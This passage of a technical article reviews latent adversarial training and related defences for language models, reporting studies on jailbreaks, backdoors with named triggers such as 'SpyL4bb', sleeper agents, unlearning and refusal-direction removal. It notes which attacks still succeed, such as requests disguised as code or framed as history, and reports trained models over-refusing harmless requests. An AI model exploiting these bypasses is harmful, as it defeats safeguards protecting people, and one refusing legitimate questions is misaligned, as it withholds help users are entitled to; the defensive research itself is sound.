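The best-known attack of this kind, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest which tokens to swap, but it still has to run the model on many candidate prompts to find the best swap. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a single attack in R2D2, a method that trains a model against GCG prompts, took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, which compute the gradients. One weight update for a 7-billion-parameter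 Mistral model took 26 minutes on one graphics processor.

Training on short suffixes may reduce the computation required. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence from Fu and colleagues that this also protects against much longer suffixes. Even so, it describes generating token-based attacks during training as often impractical.

Even with a faster search, a developer who trains against GCG suffixes has no guarantee that the model will behave safely when it is given role-play prompts, prompts in rare languages or the unknown trigger of a backdoor. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that made it behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training could even strengthen this backdoor.

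### Why change the activations?

Activations are continuous, so gradient search works on them much as it does on pixels. This solves the speed problem. The argument that it also helps with coverage is more speculative.

One of the backdoored models in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments had the trigger "SpyL4bb". A search through prompts would have to find that string, or something close to it. The string works by changing the model's activations so that the later layers produce harmful text. An adversary working at a middle layer can search for such a change directly, without knowing what text would cause it. Casper and colleagues expect this to be easier than searching through prompts because the middle layers represent the input in a more compressed and abstract form.

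Real prompts can produce only some of the mathematically possible activations, so the adversary has more freedom than any user. This lets training cover prompts that nobody has thought of, but training may also be wasted on activations that no prompt could produce. To limit this, Casper and colleagues clip the disturbed activations to between the lowest and highest values in the undisturbed batch. This limit is crude, because values that are normal individually can still form a combination that never occurs.

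### The objective and the training loop

Split the model at the layer where the adversary acts. Let $f_\theta$ be the part below, which turns a prompt $x_i$ into activations, and $g_\theta$ the part above, which turns activations into an answer. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss $L$ is a number that is high when the model gives the desired answer $y_i$ a low probability. Casper and colleagues' version of latent adversarial training solves

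$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $\delta_i$ is the adversary's change to the activations, or perturbation, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest length it may have. The inner part, the max, finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget for each example. The outer part, the min, finds weights for which even that perturbation does little damage. Ordinary adversarial training has the same objective except that it adds $\delta_i$ to the input, giving $f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i)$.

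No formula gives the exact solution for a large network, so the software alternates between the two parts. For each batch of examples, it does the following:

1. It runs the prompts through the lower layers to get their activations.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$ and moves $\delta$ a small step in the direction that makes the model do worse. If $\delta$ is now longer than the budget, it shortens $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$. It repeats this step several times.
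3. It keeps $\delta$ fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model gives the desired answer anyway.
4. It also trains the model on ordinary requests, with no perturbation.

The second step is projected gradient descent, the usual name even when, as here, the loss goes up. With a step size of $\eta$, it is

$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta\,\nabla_\delta L, \qquad \text{then, if } |\delta| > \varepsilon, \quad \delta \leftarrow \varepsilon\,\frac{\delta}{|\delta|}.$$

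If the budget is 5 and a step takes $\delta$ to (6, 8), which has length 10, the projection scales it back to (3, 4) without changing its direction.

Each inner step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, so a weight update with ten inner steps takes about eleven of each, instead of the one in normal fine-tuning. The perturbations are no longer useful after the update because they were tailored to the old weights and those particular prompts.

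The ordinary requests in step 4 keep the model useful. Without them, training could produce a model that refuses everything, since such a model is perfectly safe against perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 to reproduce good answers to harmless requests. For Llama 3, they instead penalised the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities move from those of the original model, and found that this generally preserved performance better.

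The choice of ordinary requests also matters. R2D2 includes them in its training, yet Xhonneux and colleagues found that an R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but did not refuse "Could you please explain to me how to build a bomb?". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse anything phrased that way. Training on harmless commands in the same style would have made it less likely to learn this.

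### A linear example

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the score $w \cdot h$ is above zero, where $h$ is the activation and the vector $w$ stands in for all the later layers. The first number in $h$ tracks how dangerous the topic is, and the second tracks how aggressive the wording is. The model has $w = (0, 2)$, and an aggressive request for something dangerous has $h = (4, 3)$. The score is $0 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot 3 = 6$, so the model refuses, but only because of the wording.

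A perturbation changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, which is lowest when $\delta$ has the maximum length and points exactly away from $w$:

$$\delta = -\varepsilon\,\frac{w}{|w|}, \qquad w\cdot(h+\delta) = w \cdot h - \varepsilon\,|w|$$

With a budget of 4, the worst perturbation is (0, −4). It lowers the score by $4 \times 2 = 8$, to −2, so the model complies. The model might compute the perturbed activation, (4, −1), for a polite request on the same dangerous topic.

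The table shows what happens if training changes $w$ while $h$ stays the same.

| $w$ | Score of $h = (4, 3)$ | Largest drop at $\varepsilon = 4$ | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), before training | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| (0, 4), twice as long | 12 | 16 | −4 |
| (1.6, 1.2), turned towards $h$ | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Making the model more confident by doubling $w$ doesn't help, because the adversary's effect doubles as well. The model withstands the attack only if

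$$\frac{w\cdot h}{|w|} > \varepsilon,$$

that is, if $h$ reaches further along $w$ than the budget allows the adversary to push it back. Turning $w$ achieves this. The new vector has the same length as the old one, but it takes both the topic and the wording into account, and the adversary can no longer cancel the refusal by changing the wording alone.

Turning $w$ only helps up to a point, because an activation of length 5 cannot reach further than 5 along any direction. With a budget of 6, no choice of $w$ is enough. The lower layers then have to change so that the request produces a longer activation, such as (5.6, 4.2), which scores 14 without an attack and still scores 2 under attack. In principle, training could also achieve this by lengthening *every* activation, which would weaken attacks with a fixed budget without making the model any better at recognising dangerous requests.

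Another shortcut would be to add a constant to every score. With 10 added, the original model would score 8 under attack, but it would also refuse every harmless request that used to score between −10 and 0. The ordinary training data is meant to prevent this over-refusal.

The example also shows why the method needs an adversary rather than random noise. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random perturbation typically changes the score by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much as the worst perturbation of the same length. For a model with 1,600 numbers per activation, that is about a fortieth. Casper and colleagues trained some models under random perturbations to separate the effect of the adversary from that of noise.

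In the linear case, the gradient is the same everywhere, so a single step finds the worst perturbation. In a real network, the gradient changes as $\delta$ grows, so the software usually takes several small steps. One step may sometimes be enough, though. Xhonneux and colleagues tried a version of their training method with one large step and found comparable gains in robustness, with slightly worse general performance.

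### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The adversary in Casper and colleagues' objective is untargeted, which means it tries to make the desired answer unlikely regardless of what replaces it. The model may then produce harmful instructions, an irrelevant answer or gibberish. Developers therefore don't need any examples of bad behaviour. In their text-generation experiments, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 10,000 desirable examples while the adversary tried to make it do badly on them.

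Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted version adds an undesirable answer to each training example. Let $c$ be the good answer, for instance a refusal, and $r$ the harmful one. To defend against jailbreaks, the adversary chooses $\delta$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(r \mid h+\delta) - \log\big(1 - P(c \mid h+\delta)\big)$$

and the training step then chooses weights to minimise the same expression with the answers swapped, plus the loss on ordinary requests:

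$$L_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(c \mid h+\delta) - \log\big(1 - P(r \mid h+\delta)\big)$$

The first term in each makes one answer more likely, and the second makes the other less likely. The probabilities below show one round. They are invented, and are far higher than those of any complete answer in practice.

| | Refusal | Harmful answer | $L_{\text{attack}}$ | $L_{\text{defence}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
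| No perturbation | 90% | 2% | 6.21 | 0.13 |
| After the inner steps | 20% | 60% | 0.73 | 2.53 |

Without the perturbation, the defence loss is close to zero, so fine-tuning has almost no effect on the model. The perturbation raises the loss to 2.53, which provides a strong training signal. Strictly speaking, this is no longer a min-max problem, because the adversary minimises its own loss instead of maximising the defender's, but in practice the two objectives are close to opposites.

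The adversary perturbs only the activations at the prompt's tokens. The attack and the defence use different answers, so a perturbation at the tokens of one answer could not be reused on the other.

Developers need to know roughly what the bad behaviour looks like, but not what triggers it. For the backdoored models, Sheshadri and colleagues took harmful answers from a separate dataset and used no text the models had produced in response to the trigger. The same approach works for unlearning, which means making a model forget something. If the model is to forget Harry Potter, the adversary looks for perturbations that help the model predict the text of the books, and training makes the model predict that text badly despite the perturbations.

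The choice of target also limits what the training protects against. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use the method on a model that answers questions about confidential documents. Their adversary tries to make the model reveal names, places and other private details, and training suppresses these. However, the training targets the literal details, and a model can also reveal a secret by describing it. Duddu and He therefore add a step after the model that checks each answer for indirect leaks, and another that rewrites the flagged answers.

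### Layers, budgets and steps in practice

Casper and colleagues perturbed one layer, chosen by trial, which for Llama 2 was layer 4 of 32. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing several layers at once, each with its own budget, and settled on four layers spread evenly through the network. Two papers from 2026 follow this pattern with quite different settings. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares a new steering technique against the method.

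| | Assogba and colleagues | Duddu and He |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Resisting jailbreaks | Keeping private details out of answers |
| Model sizes | 2 to 9 billion parameters | 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| Where the adversary acts | Embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 | Four layers, at about 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of the depth |
| Budget $\varepsilon$ | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Inner steps per attack | 16 | 8 |
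| Training steps | 500 | 60 |
| Weight updates per training step | 4 | 2 |

Both train LoRA adapters and leave the original weights frozen. Duddu and He also skip any token in the private details whose probability under the model is already below about 0.7%, so that training concentrates on the leaks that are still likely.

The threefold difference between the budgets in the table doesn't mean that one adversary was three times as strong as the other. Activations differ in length between models and layers, so a perturbation of length 2 may be large in one model or layer and trivial in another. The budget is also only an upper limit. If each of 16 inner steps moves $\delta$ by 0.1, $\delta$ can reach a length of at most 1.6, whether the budget is 2 or 6.

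Even within a layer, a perturbation's length is a questionable measure of its size. Suppose activations normally vary by about 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A perturbation of length 2 is within the normal range along the first but far outside it along the second. In one unlearning experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues tried to correct for this by rescaling the space so that activations varied equally in all directions, then applying the budget. The model forgot less than it did without rescaling but kept more of its general ability. Casper and colleagues tried a similar normalisation and saw no clear difference.

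Developers choose the settings for latent adversarial training largely by trial. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the perturbation is hard to interpret or to select in a principled way, and that their method takes more effort to configure than ordinary adversarial training. Duddu and He ran an extensive grid search. A poor result can therefore mean that the method doesn't suit the problem or that someone chose the wrong perturbation size, and it is hard to tell which.

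### Perturbing the embeddings

Three related methods each change one part of the procedure. Xhonneux and colleagues' continuous adversarial training is the closest, and it perturbs the token embeddings. The adversary adjusts the perturbation over ten steps to make a harmful answer more likely, and the model then trains with much the same losses as in targeted latent adversarial training. The limit on each token's perturbation is between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding vector. A weight update takes 3.2 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for R2D2, although R2D2 also uses larger batches.

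At this point the model has not yet combined the words, so the adversary can change their individual meanings but cannot directly change something more abstract, such as whether the request as a whole seems harmful. To do that, it has to find changes to the words that have this effect after passing through all the layers. The two methods can also be combined. Sheshadri and colleagues did this in their jailbreak experiments, and the first entry in Assogba and colleagues' list of layers is the embeddings.

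It isn't obvious why training against perturbed word embeddings should protect a model from prompts made of real words. Across a few versions of one Gemma model, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, which is encouraging but comes from very little data. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It derives a bound on the harm from attacks on the original input for a simplified transformer with linear attention, and the bound gets tighter as the perturbations in training get larger. Real models are not linear, so the result makes this protection plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

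Some jailbreaks rewrite the entire request, which changes it much more than slightly shifting each word does. *MixAT* (2025) therefore trains on both real adversarial prompts and continuous perturbations.

### Removing a refusal direction

In the linear example, developers who already knew $w$ could write down the worst perturbation without searching for it. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) uses the refusal direction as an estimate of $w$. Other researchers had already used this direction to switch refusals off. The paper's method, ReFAT, computes the direction as the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. During training, ReFAT removes it from the activations on some of the harmful requests, so the model has to learn to refuse without it.

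The direction changes as training updates the weights, so the software recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, using only forward passes. Yu and colleagues count an average of 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass per training step, compared with 11 of each for latent adversarial training.

The shortcut depends on jailbreaks working mainly by weakening this one direction. Yu and colleagues tested this on three models. They took prompts from four kinds of successful jailbreak and reset the activations along the refusal direction to their average value for plain harmful requests. This disabled nearly all of the attacks, which is good evidence that they depended on that direction.

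Their second argument, that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, is weaker. They compared this direction with 99 random ones and found that, when taken from the last few layers, it did more damage than nearly all of them. But in a linear model with 4,096 dimensions, the most damaging of 99 random directions would typically have only about 4% of the effect of the worst perturbation, so a direction can do more damage than all of them and still be far from the worst case.

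ReFAT is also limited by the prompts used to compute its direction. Some GCG prompts still worked on the trained Llama 3 by getting it to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because the harmless instructions used for the direction contained little of either. A gradient search isn't tied to a fixed direction, so it could in principle find these weaknesses, but it takes about ten times as much compute.

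### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) does without an adversary altogether. Instead of disturbing the activations and training the model to answer well, the method trains the model so that its own activations go astray when it starts to process harmful content. It requires one set of harmful texts and one set of ordinary texts. For each text, the software compares the activation $h$ in the original model with the activation $h'$ in the model under training. In the version that Assogba and colleagues describe, the loss is

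$$c_s\,\max\big(0,\, \cos(h_s, h_s')\big) + c_r\,|h_r - h_r'|$$

where $s$ marks harmful texts and $r$ marks ordinary ones. The first term is at its maximum when the new activation points the same way as the old one, and it reaches zero once they are at a right angle. If a harmful text used to produce (3, 4), the activation (4, −3) would satisfy it completely. The second term keeps activations on ordinary texts where they were.

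Assogba and colleagues apply this loss at layers 10 and 20 for 500 training steps. At the start, all the weight is on rerouting harmful activations. The weight on preserving ordinary activations rises steadily until the two weights are equal at the end of training.

The later layers were not trained to use the rerouted activations, so the model tends to produce broken text at that point instead of harmful instructions. The method responds to the harmful content rather than the prompt, so it depends less on how an attack is worded. However, it assumes that a jailbroken model processes this content much as it processes the harmful training texts. Latent adversarial training instead assumes that the adversary's perturbations resemble what real attacks do, and it trains the model to give a proper refusal.

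*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* also suggests combining the method with a probe. After rerouting, the activation vectors often become much longer, which a probe should easily detect. The system could then stop the model and show the user a clear message that the request is considered harmful.

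## What latent adversarial training has achieved

Latent adversarial training has made small language models much harder to jailbreak, even with kinds of attack not used in training. It has also weakened backdoors without anyone supplying the trigger, using a fraction of the compute needed to train on adversarial prompts. But requests disguised as code still work almost as well as before, and the trained models refuse many harmless questions that sound dangerous.

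### Backdoors and unforeseen attacks

In 2024, Casper and colleagues tested whether latent adversarial training protects against failures that nobody had trained for. They planted eight backdoors in each of several models, then fine-tuned the models on data that contained none of the triggers. They compared latent adversarial training with random changes to the activations and with ordinary adversarial training, which altered the pixels of images and the word embeddings of text.

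A developer can often make a model more robust by giving up some accuracy on ordinary inputs. Casper and colleagues therefore trained many versions of each model and looked at those that no other version beat on both robustness and accuracy. The area under the curve through these versions gives each method a single score.

For a ResNet-50 image classifier, all the best trade-offs came from latent adversarial training. Against 18 kinds of attack not used in training, it improved the area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a small patch in the image, but only 1.5% for those triggered by a natural feature of the scene. Ordinary adversarial training left most versions of the classifier more vulnerable to the 18 attacks than before.

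The results for language were weaker. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, latent adversarial training had an advantage of about 1%, both for attacks written by people and for backdoors. Casper and colleagues also fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on two datasets, with the same eight backdoors both times. Latent adversarial training removed the backdoors better than perturbing the embeddings did with one dataset, but worse with the other.

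In some runs with Llama 2, all three methods made a backdoor stronger. A developer could not easily notice this, because measuring a backdoor's strength requires knowing the trigger.

### Jailbreaks

Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. Sheshadri and colleagues did, in a paper from 2024 that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025. They began with refusal training, which is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, and added the targeted adversary at the embeddings and four deeper layers. They then tried six attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3:

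| Attack success rate | Original model | Refusal training | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (searches for a string of tokens) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
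| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The training data contained harmful requests but none of these attacks, so the last column is evidence that robustness to disturbed activations carries over to text attacks. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of ordinary harmless requests.

Simpler methods account for some of the improvement. Refusal training alone accounts for most of it on every attack except PAIR. The table also doesn't separate the effect of perturbing the deeper layers from that of perturbing the embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues did separate them on Llama 2, where perturbing only the embeddings already cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%. Perturbing the deeper layers as well gave the best robustness on average, but there was little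 room left for improvement.

The absolute numbers also depend heavily on the automatic grader that decides whether an attack succeeded. PAIR's success rate on the original Llama 3 was 8.9% under one grader and 54% under another. The methods' relative results were similar under both graders, so comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than comparisons between studies.

The clearest advantage of latent adversarial training was that it needed less compute. R2D2, which trains on GCG prompts, used 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training. Latent adversarial training used 9 times as many, and on Llama 2 it did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. The gap in GPU hours was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as many as latent adversarial training, because a count of passes doesn't reflect how many of them can run in parallel.

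Training also worked better when the adversary had a harmful answer to aim for. An untargeted adversary gave similar protection against some attacks but much less against prefilling and GCG. People could still write prompts by hand that got past even the targeted version. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, got their trained Llama 3 to explain how to make a weapon by presenting the request as a question about history.

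### Backdoors with an unknown trigger

For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues used five models in which another group had planted a trigger that unlocks harmful answers. They fine-tuned each model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers, with and without the latent adversary. A separate model scored the safety of the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the scores for four of the models when the prompt contained the trigger:

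| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with latent adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |

DPO alone did little for some of these models and slightly strengthened the backdoor in the fifth. Adding the latent adversary made a large difference in all five, but it did not always remove the backdoor completely. The model with the "ILoveAppleJuice" trigger scored 3.95 on prompts without the trigger, so the trigger still made its answers considerably less safe.

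Latent adversarial training lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point in nearly every case. The exception was a model also trained on an approximate reconstruction of its trigger, which lost 2.3 points.

Sheshadri and colleagues' results are too narrow to support their suggestion that their method solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger appears. All five backdoors made the model produce openly harmful text of a kind available in public datasets, and the adversary needed such text as its target. If a backdoor made a model add subtle faults to computer code, developers would have to guess this before they could choose suitable examples.

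### Unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues also used the method to make Llama 2 forget Harry Potter, then tried to restore the knowledge by including a summary of the books in the prompt. The original model scored 0.575 on a measure of familiarity with the books. Fine-tuning alone reduced this to 0.116, and adding the latent adversary reduced it to 0.039 but lowered MMLU accuracy by a further 1.7 points.

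A more serious test was removing dangerous biological knowledge from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that originally answered 62.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. One unlearning method lowered this to 37.4% on its own and to 26.9% with the adversary, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

An attacker who can fine-tune the model could easily reverse the forgetting, and training with the adversary made this only a little harder. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained the models up to 20 times on the same two examples from the forgotten material. The score rose to 63.0% for the model trained without the adversary and to 55.4% for the one trained with it. Averaged over all their unlearning experiments, retraining recovered 75% of the lost performance in models trained without the adversary and 60% in models trained with it.

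### From disturbed activations to real prompts

The objective of latent adversarial training does not guarantee any protection against text. Suppose an attacker changes a prompt $x$ into $x'$ with the same number of tokens. At the layer where the adversary acts, the activations change by

$$\Delta = f_\theta(x') - f_\theta(x).$$

Training covers this attack if $|\Delta| \le \varepsilon$ and the adversary has found the worst perturbations within that budget. Most jailbreaks don't meet these conditions. A GCG suffix adds new tokens, while the adversary only perturbs tokens already in the prompt. A translated or rewritten request has no token-by-token match with the original. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the protection carries over.

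The clearest evidence that it does comes from *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* by He, Lin and colleagues (2026). They turned three language models into classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive, trained them with different defences, and attacked them with GCG suffixes.

| GCG success rate | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | Pythia, 1.4 billion |
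|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| R2D2 (trained on adversarial text) | 58% | 35% | 19% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8% | 35% | 19% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2% | 10% | 14% |

Latent adversarial training protected better against adversarial text than training on such text did, although He and colleagues note that R2D2 might improve with more training. The classifiers still judged about 95% of ordinary reviews correctly. But a chat model can go wrong in many more ways than a classifier with only two possible answers.

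Assogba and colleagues used latent adversarial training as a baseline for their own method, which steers with features from a sparse autoencoder. They tested both on four chat models with twelve jailbreaks, half of which put the request into a fixed template, while the rest rewrote it, for instance by adding an appeal to authority. Latent adversarial training reached higher peak safety than steering on three of the four models. On Llama 3.1 it was about as safe as steering but reduced the model's general usefulness markedly more. The comparison was uneven because latent adversarial training used roughly twice as much training data. Developers can also adjust steering while the model runs, whereas a trained model has one fixed balance between safety and usefulness.

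Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of the limits of this protection in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*. They applied targeted latent adversarial training to three chat models and tried seven attacks. The table gives average scores for four of the attacks, before and after training. Higher scores mean more harmful answers, but because they are averages, they can't be read as success rates.

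| Attack | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 → 6.9 | 29.8 → 4.5 | 63.3 → 9.7 |
| TAP (another model searches for a good rewrite) | 34.3 → 17.7 | 21.2 → 7.8 | 65.5 → 19.3 |
| Request in other languages | 15.8 → 6.4 | 10.0 → 4.2 | 34.5 → 11.3 |
| CodeChameleon (request disguised as a coding task) | 23.3 → 19.9 | 22.3 → 19.2 | 25.9 → 22.8 |

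The results for other languages are encouraging, since translation changes every word of a request. The results for code are poor on all three models. Three related methods did no better against code, including ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction during training.

Chen and colleagues blame the adversary's lack of variety. A targeted adversary always pushes the model towards the same sort of harmful answer, usually direct compliance, so the model is never trained to refuse when the harmful answer takes the form of a program. Their alternative has no target answer. It adds 64 vectors at layer 10 and adjusts them to make their effects at layer 20 large and different from each other. If $c_k$ is the average effect of vector $k$, the adversary maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix with columns $c_1$ to $c_{64}$.

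An example with two vectors shows why this rewards variety. If both effects have length 3, their nuclear norm is $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2$ when they point the same way and $3 + 3 = 6$ when they are at right angles.

After this training, the CodeChameleon scores fell to 6.3, 8.3 and 8.9. In a separate experiment on Qwen, the 64 most dissimilar vectors out of 512 protected the model as well as all 512. Both results support the explanation that the original adversary covered too few kinds of failure. Still, Chen and colleagues warn that adding vectors tests only straight-line changes to an activation, and that real jailbreaks probably produce changes that no such set of vectors fully captures.

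### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused every alarming request would look very safe in most of these tests, so researchers check for this with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. Chen and colleagues found that latent adversarial training raised the refusal rate on these requests from 6% to 22% for Qwen 2.5, from 10% to 38% for Llama 3, and from 1% to 5% for Mistral.

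Other groups used a set of 1,000 harmless requests that models are especially likely to refuse. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 refused 53% of them before training and 99% afterwards. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reports 99.6%. These figures are higher partly because the requests are harder. Chen and colleagues also included harmless requests of this kind in their training data, which should reduce such refusals.

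The near-total refusal casts some doubt on the low attack success rates. The models may have partly learned to refuse whenever a dangerous topic comes up, whatever the user wants to know about it. That would stop most jailbreaks, since they usually leave the topic recognisable, and it might also explain why disguising a request as code still works. The ordinary requests that Sheshadri and colleagues used to check compliance would not have revealed this.

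Studies also disagree about how much latent adversarial training damages other abilities. Le and colleagues found that Llama 3's score on school arithmetic fell from 75% to 46% after the training, while its MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points. As with steering, reasoning in several steps seems to suffer more than recalling facts. They also found that Llama 2's score on MT-Bench, which measures the quality of conversation, fell from 0.63 to 0.19. Sheshadri and colleagues had measured a much smaller drop, from 0.63 to 0.59, on a single-turn version of the benchmark.

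Neither paper explains the difference. Chen and colleagues saw losses of only one to four points on an average of tests that includes arithmetic. Severe damage is evidently avoidable, but developers can't assume they have avoided it in a particular training run.

### Training on personality statements

Two groups with several members in common, Le and colleagues and Merzouk and colleagues, measured these side effects to promote an alternative called latent personality alignment. It keeps the adversary but replaces thousands of harmful requests with 66 short statements from personality questionnaires. The model learns to disagree with a statement such as "I insult people" while the adversary pushes it to agree. None of the statements mentions a harmful request, and training takes only minutes.

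In the first version, from May 2026, Le and colleagues used 45 positive statements and 21 negative ones. On Llama 3, GCG's success rate fell from 27% to 0% and TAP's from 26% to 6%, about as low as with standard latent adversarial training. The method hardly worked on Llama 2, where GCG's success rate fell from 40% to 34% and TAP's from 21% to 20%, while standard latent adversarial training brought both to 1% or less.

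Le and colleagues emphasise that their method preserved Llama 2's abilities, which is unsurprising because it changed so little else. A more aggressive version lowered GCG's success rate to 16%, but the model then answered only 60% of ordinary requests, down from 78%. Le and colleagues also present a refusal rate of 97.3% on the hard OR-Bench requests as better calibrated than 99.6%, though the two rates are practically the same for a user with a legitimate question.

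The July 2026 paper by Merzouk and colleagues is more convincing. They trained only on negative statements and added Qwen3 and Mistral. On Qwen3, nearly all attacks failed after training, and the refusal rate on the hard OR-Bench requests rose from 53% to 66%, far below the 99% after standard latent adversarial training. The comparison of attack success is less fair, because they stopped the standard training early to protect the model's abilities, which left the model more vulnerable than in the original paper.

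Mistral started with much weaker safety training, and its results are the most informative:

| Attack success rate on Mistral | Before | After 8 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 79% | 33% |
| GCG | 78% | 3% |
| AutoDAN (evolves a jailbreak template) | 81% | 1% |
| AutoPrompt | 74% | 1% |
| PAIR | 73% | 25% |
| TAP | 68% | 17% |

After training, plain harmful requests worked about ten times as often as similar requests with a GCG suffix. The model may have learned to reject strange-looking prompts more than harmful ones. PAIR and TAP, which produce fluent text, also kept more of their effect than GCG did.

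It is unclear how much the content of the personality statements matters. When Le and colleagues reversed the desired answers, TAP's success rate on Llama 3 rose from the original 26% to 38%, so the content seems to matter. But Merzouk and colleagues found that reversed, shuffled and irrelevant statements could all eventually make Qwen3 refuse harmful requests, though with much greater damage to its abilities. Simply learning to disagree under pressure may produce part of the effect. Merzouk and colleagues suggest comparing the direction for disagreement with the direction for refusal, which would help settle this, but they have not yet done so.

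### Attackers who can edit activations

Anyone with a model's weights can also attack its activations directly, by removing the refusal direction while the model runs. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied how well Llama 2 withstands this attack after Casper and colleagues' untargeted version of latent adversarial training.

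They found that latent adversarial training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although they had expected it to spread refusal over many. They took the differences between the model's activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions and measured how much of the variation lay along the two most important directions. The share was 74% after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after training with perturbed embeddings.

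Next, they removed each model's own refusal direction at every layer and sent each model 520 harmful requests. The original model still refused 106 of them, the model with latent adversarial training 88, and the model trained on perturbed embeddings 198. Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent adversarial training made the model more vulnerable, but a difference of 18 requests is within the sampling error. Only the advantage of the embedding-trained model is clear, and it was shown in a single model family.

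The earlier linear example suggests why training against a bounded push offers so little protection when the refusal direction is removed. Training lengthened an activation until it reached 7 along that direction, enough to withstand a push of 6. Removing the direction erases this component, whatever its size. Training against a bounded push gives a model no particular reason to develop a second way of recognising harm. ReFAT at least trains the model against removal of the direction.

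The direction taken from the model with latent adversarial training was also the most effective at disabling refusals in the other two models. In that sense, the training produced a cleaner representation of refusal, which is more useful to an attacker.

### Paraphrases and cheaper training

*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) applies the same idea to a problem with no attacker. Language models often answer a question well in one wording and badly in another. The method searches for a disturbance that acts like an unhelpful paraphrase, with a penalty to keep it from changing the question's meaning, and trains the model to answer well despite it. On the worst wording of each question, the model's win rate was 0.5 to 4 percentage points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. This gain is small for a method that adds a second optimisation to every training step.

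He and colleagues tried to reduce the compute that latent adversarial training requires. They estimate that searching for the perturbation takes about two-thirds of it, even with only eight inner steps. They run the search on a copy of the model with a quarter of its MLP neurons removed, keeping those that matter most to the attack. They also freeze the model's weights and train only a small correction to the activations at one layer.

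These changes cut the compute per step by 29.6% on average, with a 41% reduction for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen but only 16% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the largest model tested. But GCG's success rate rose from 2% to 15% on Llama and from 10% to 26% on Qwen. Memory use fell by 57% to 74%, which may be more useful to groups with little hardware. Pruning further didn't work. With half of the neurons removed, the perturbations no longer resembled effective attacks on the full model, and GCG succeeded 89% of the time on Pythia.

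### Small models and rival methods

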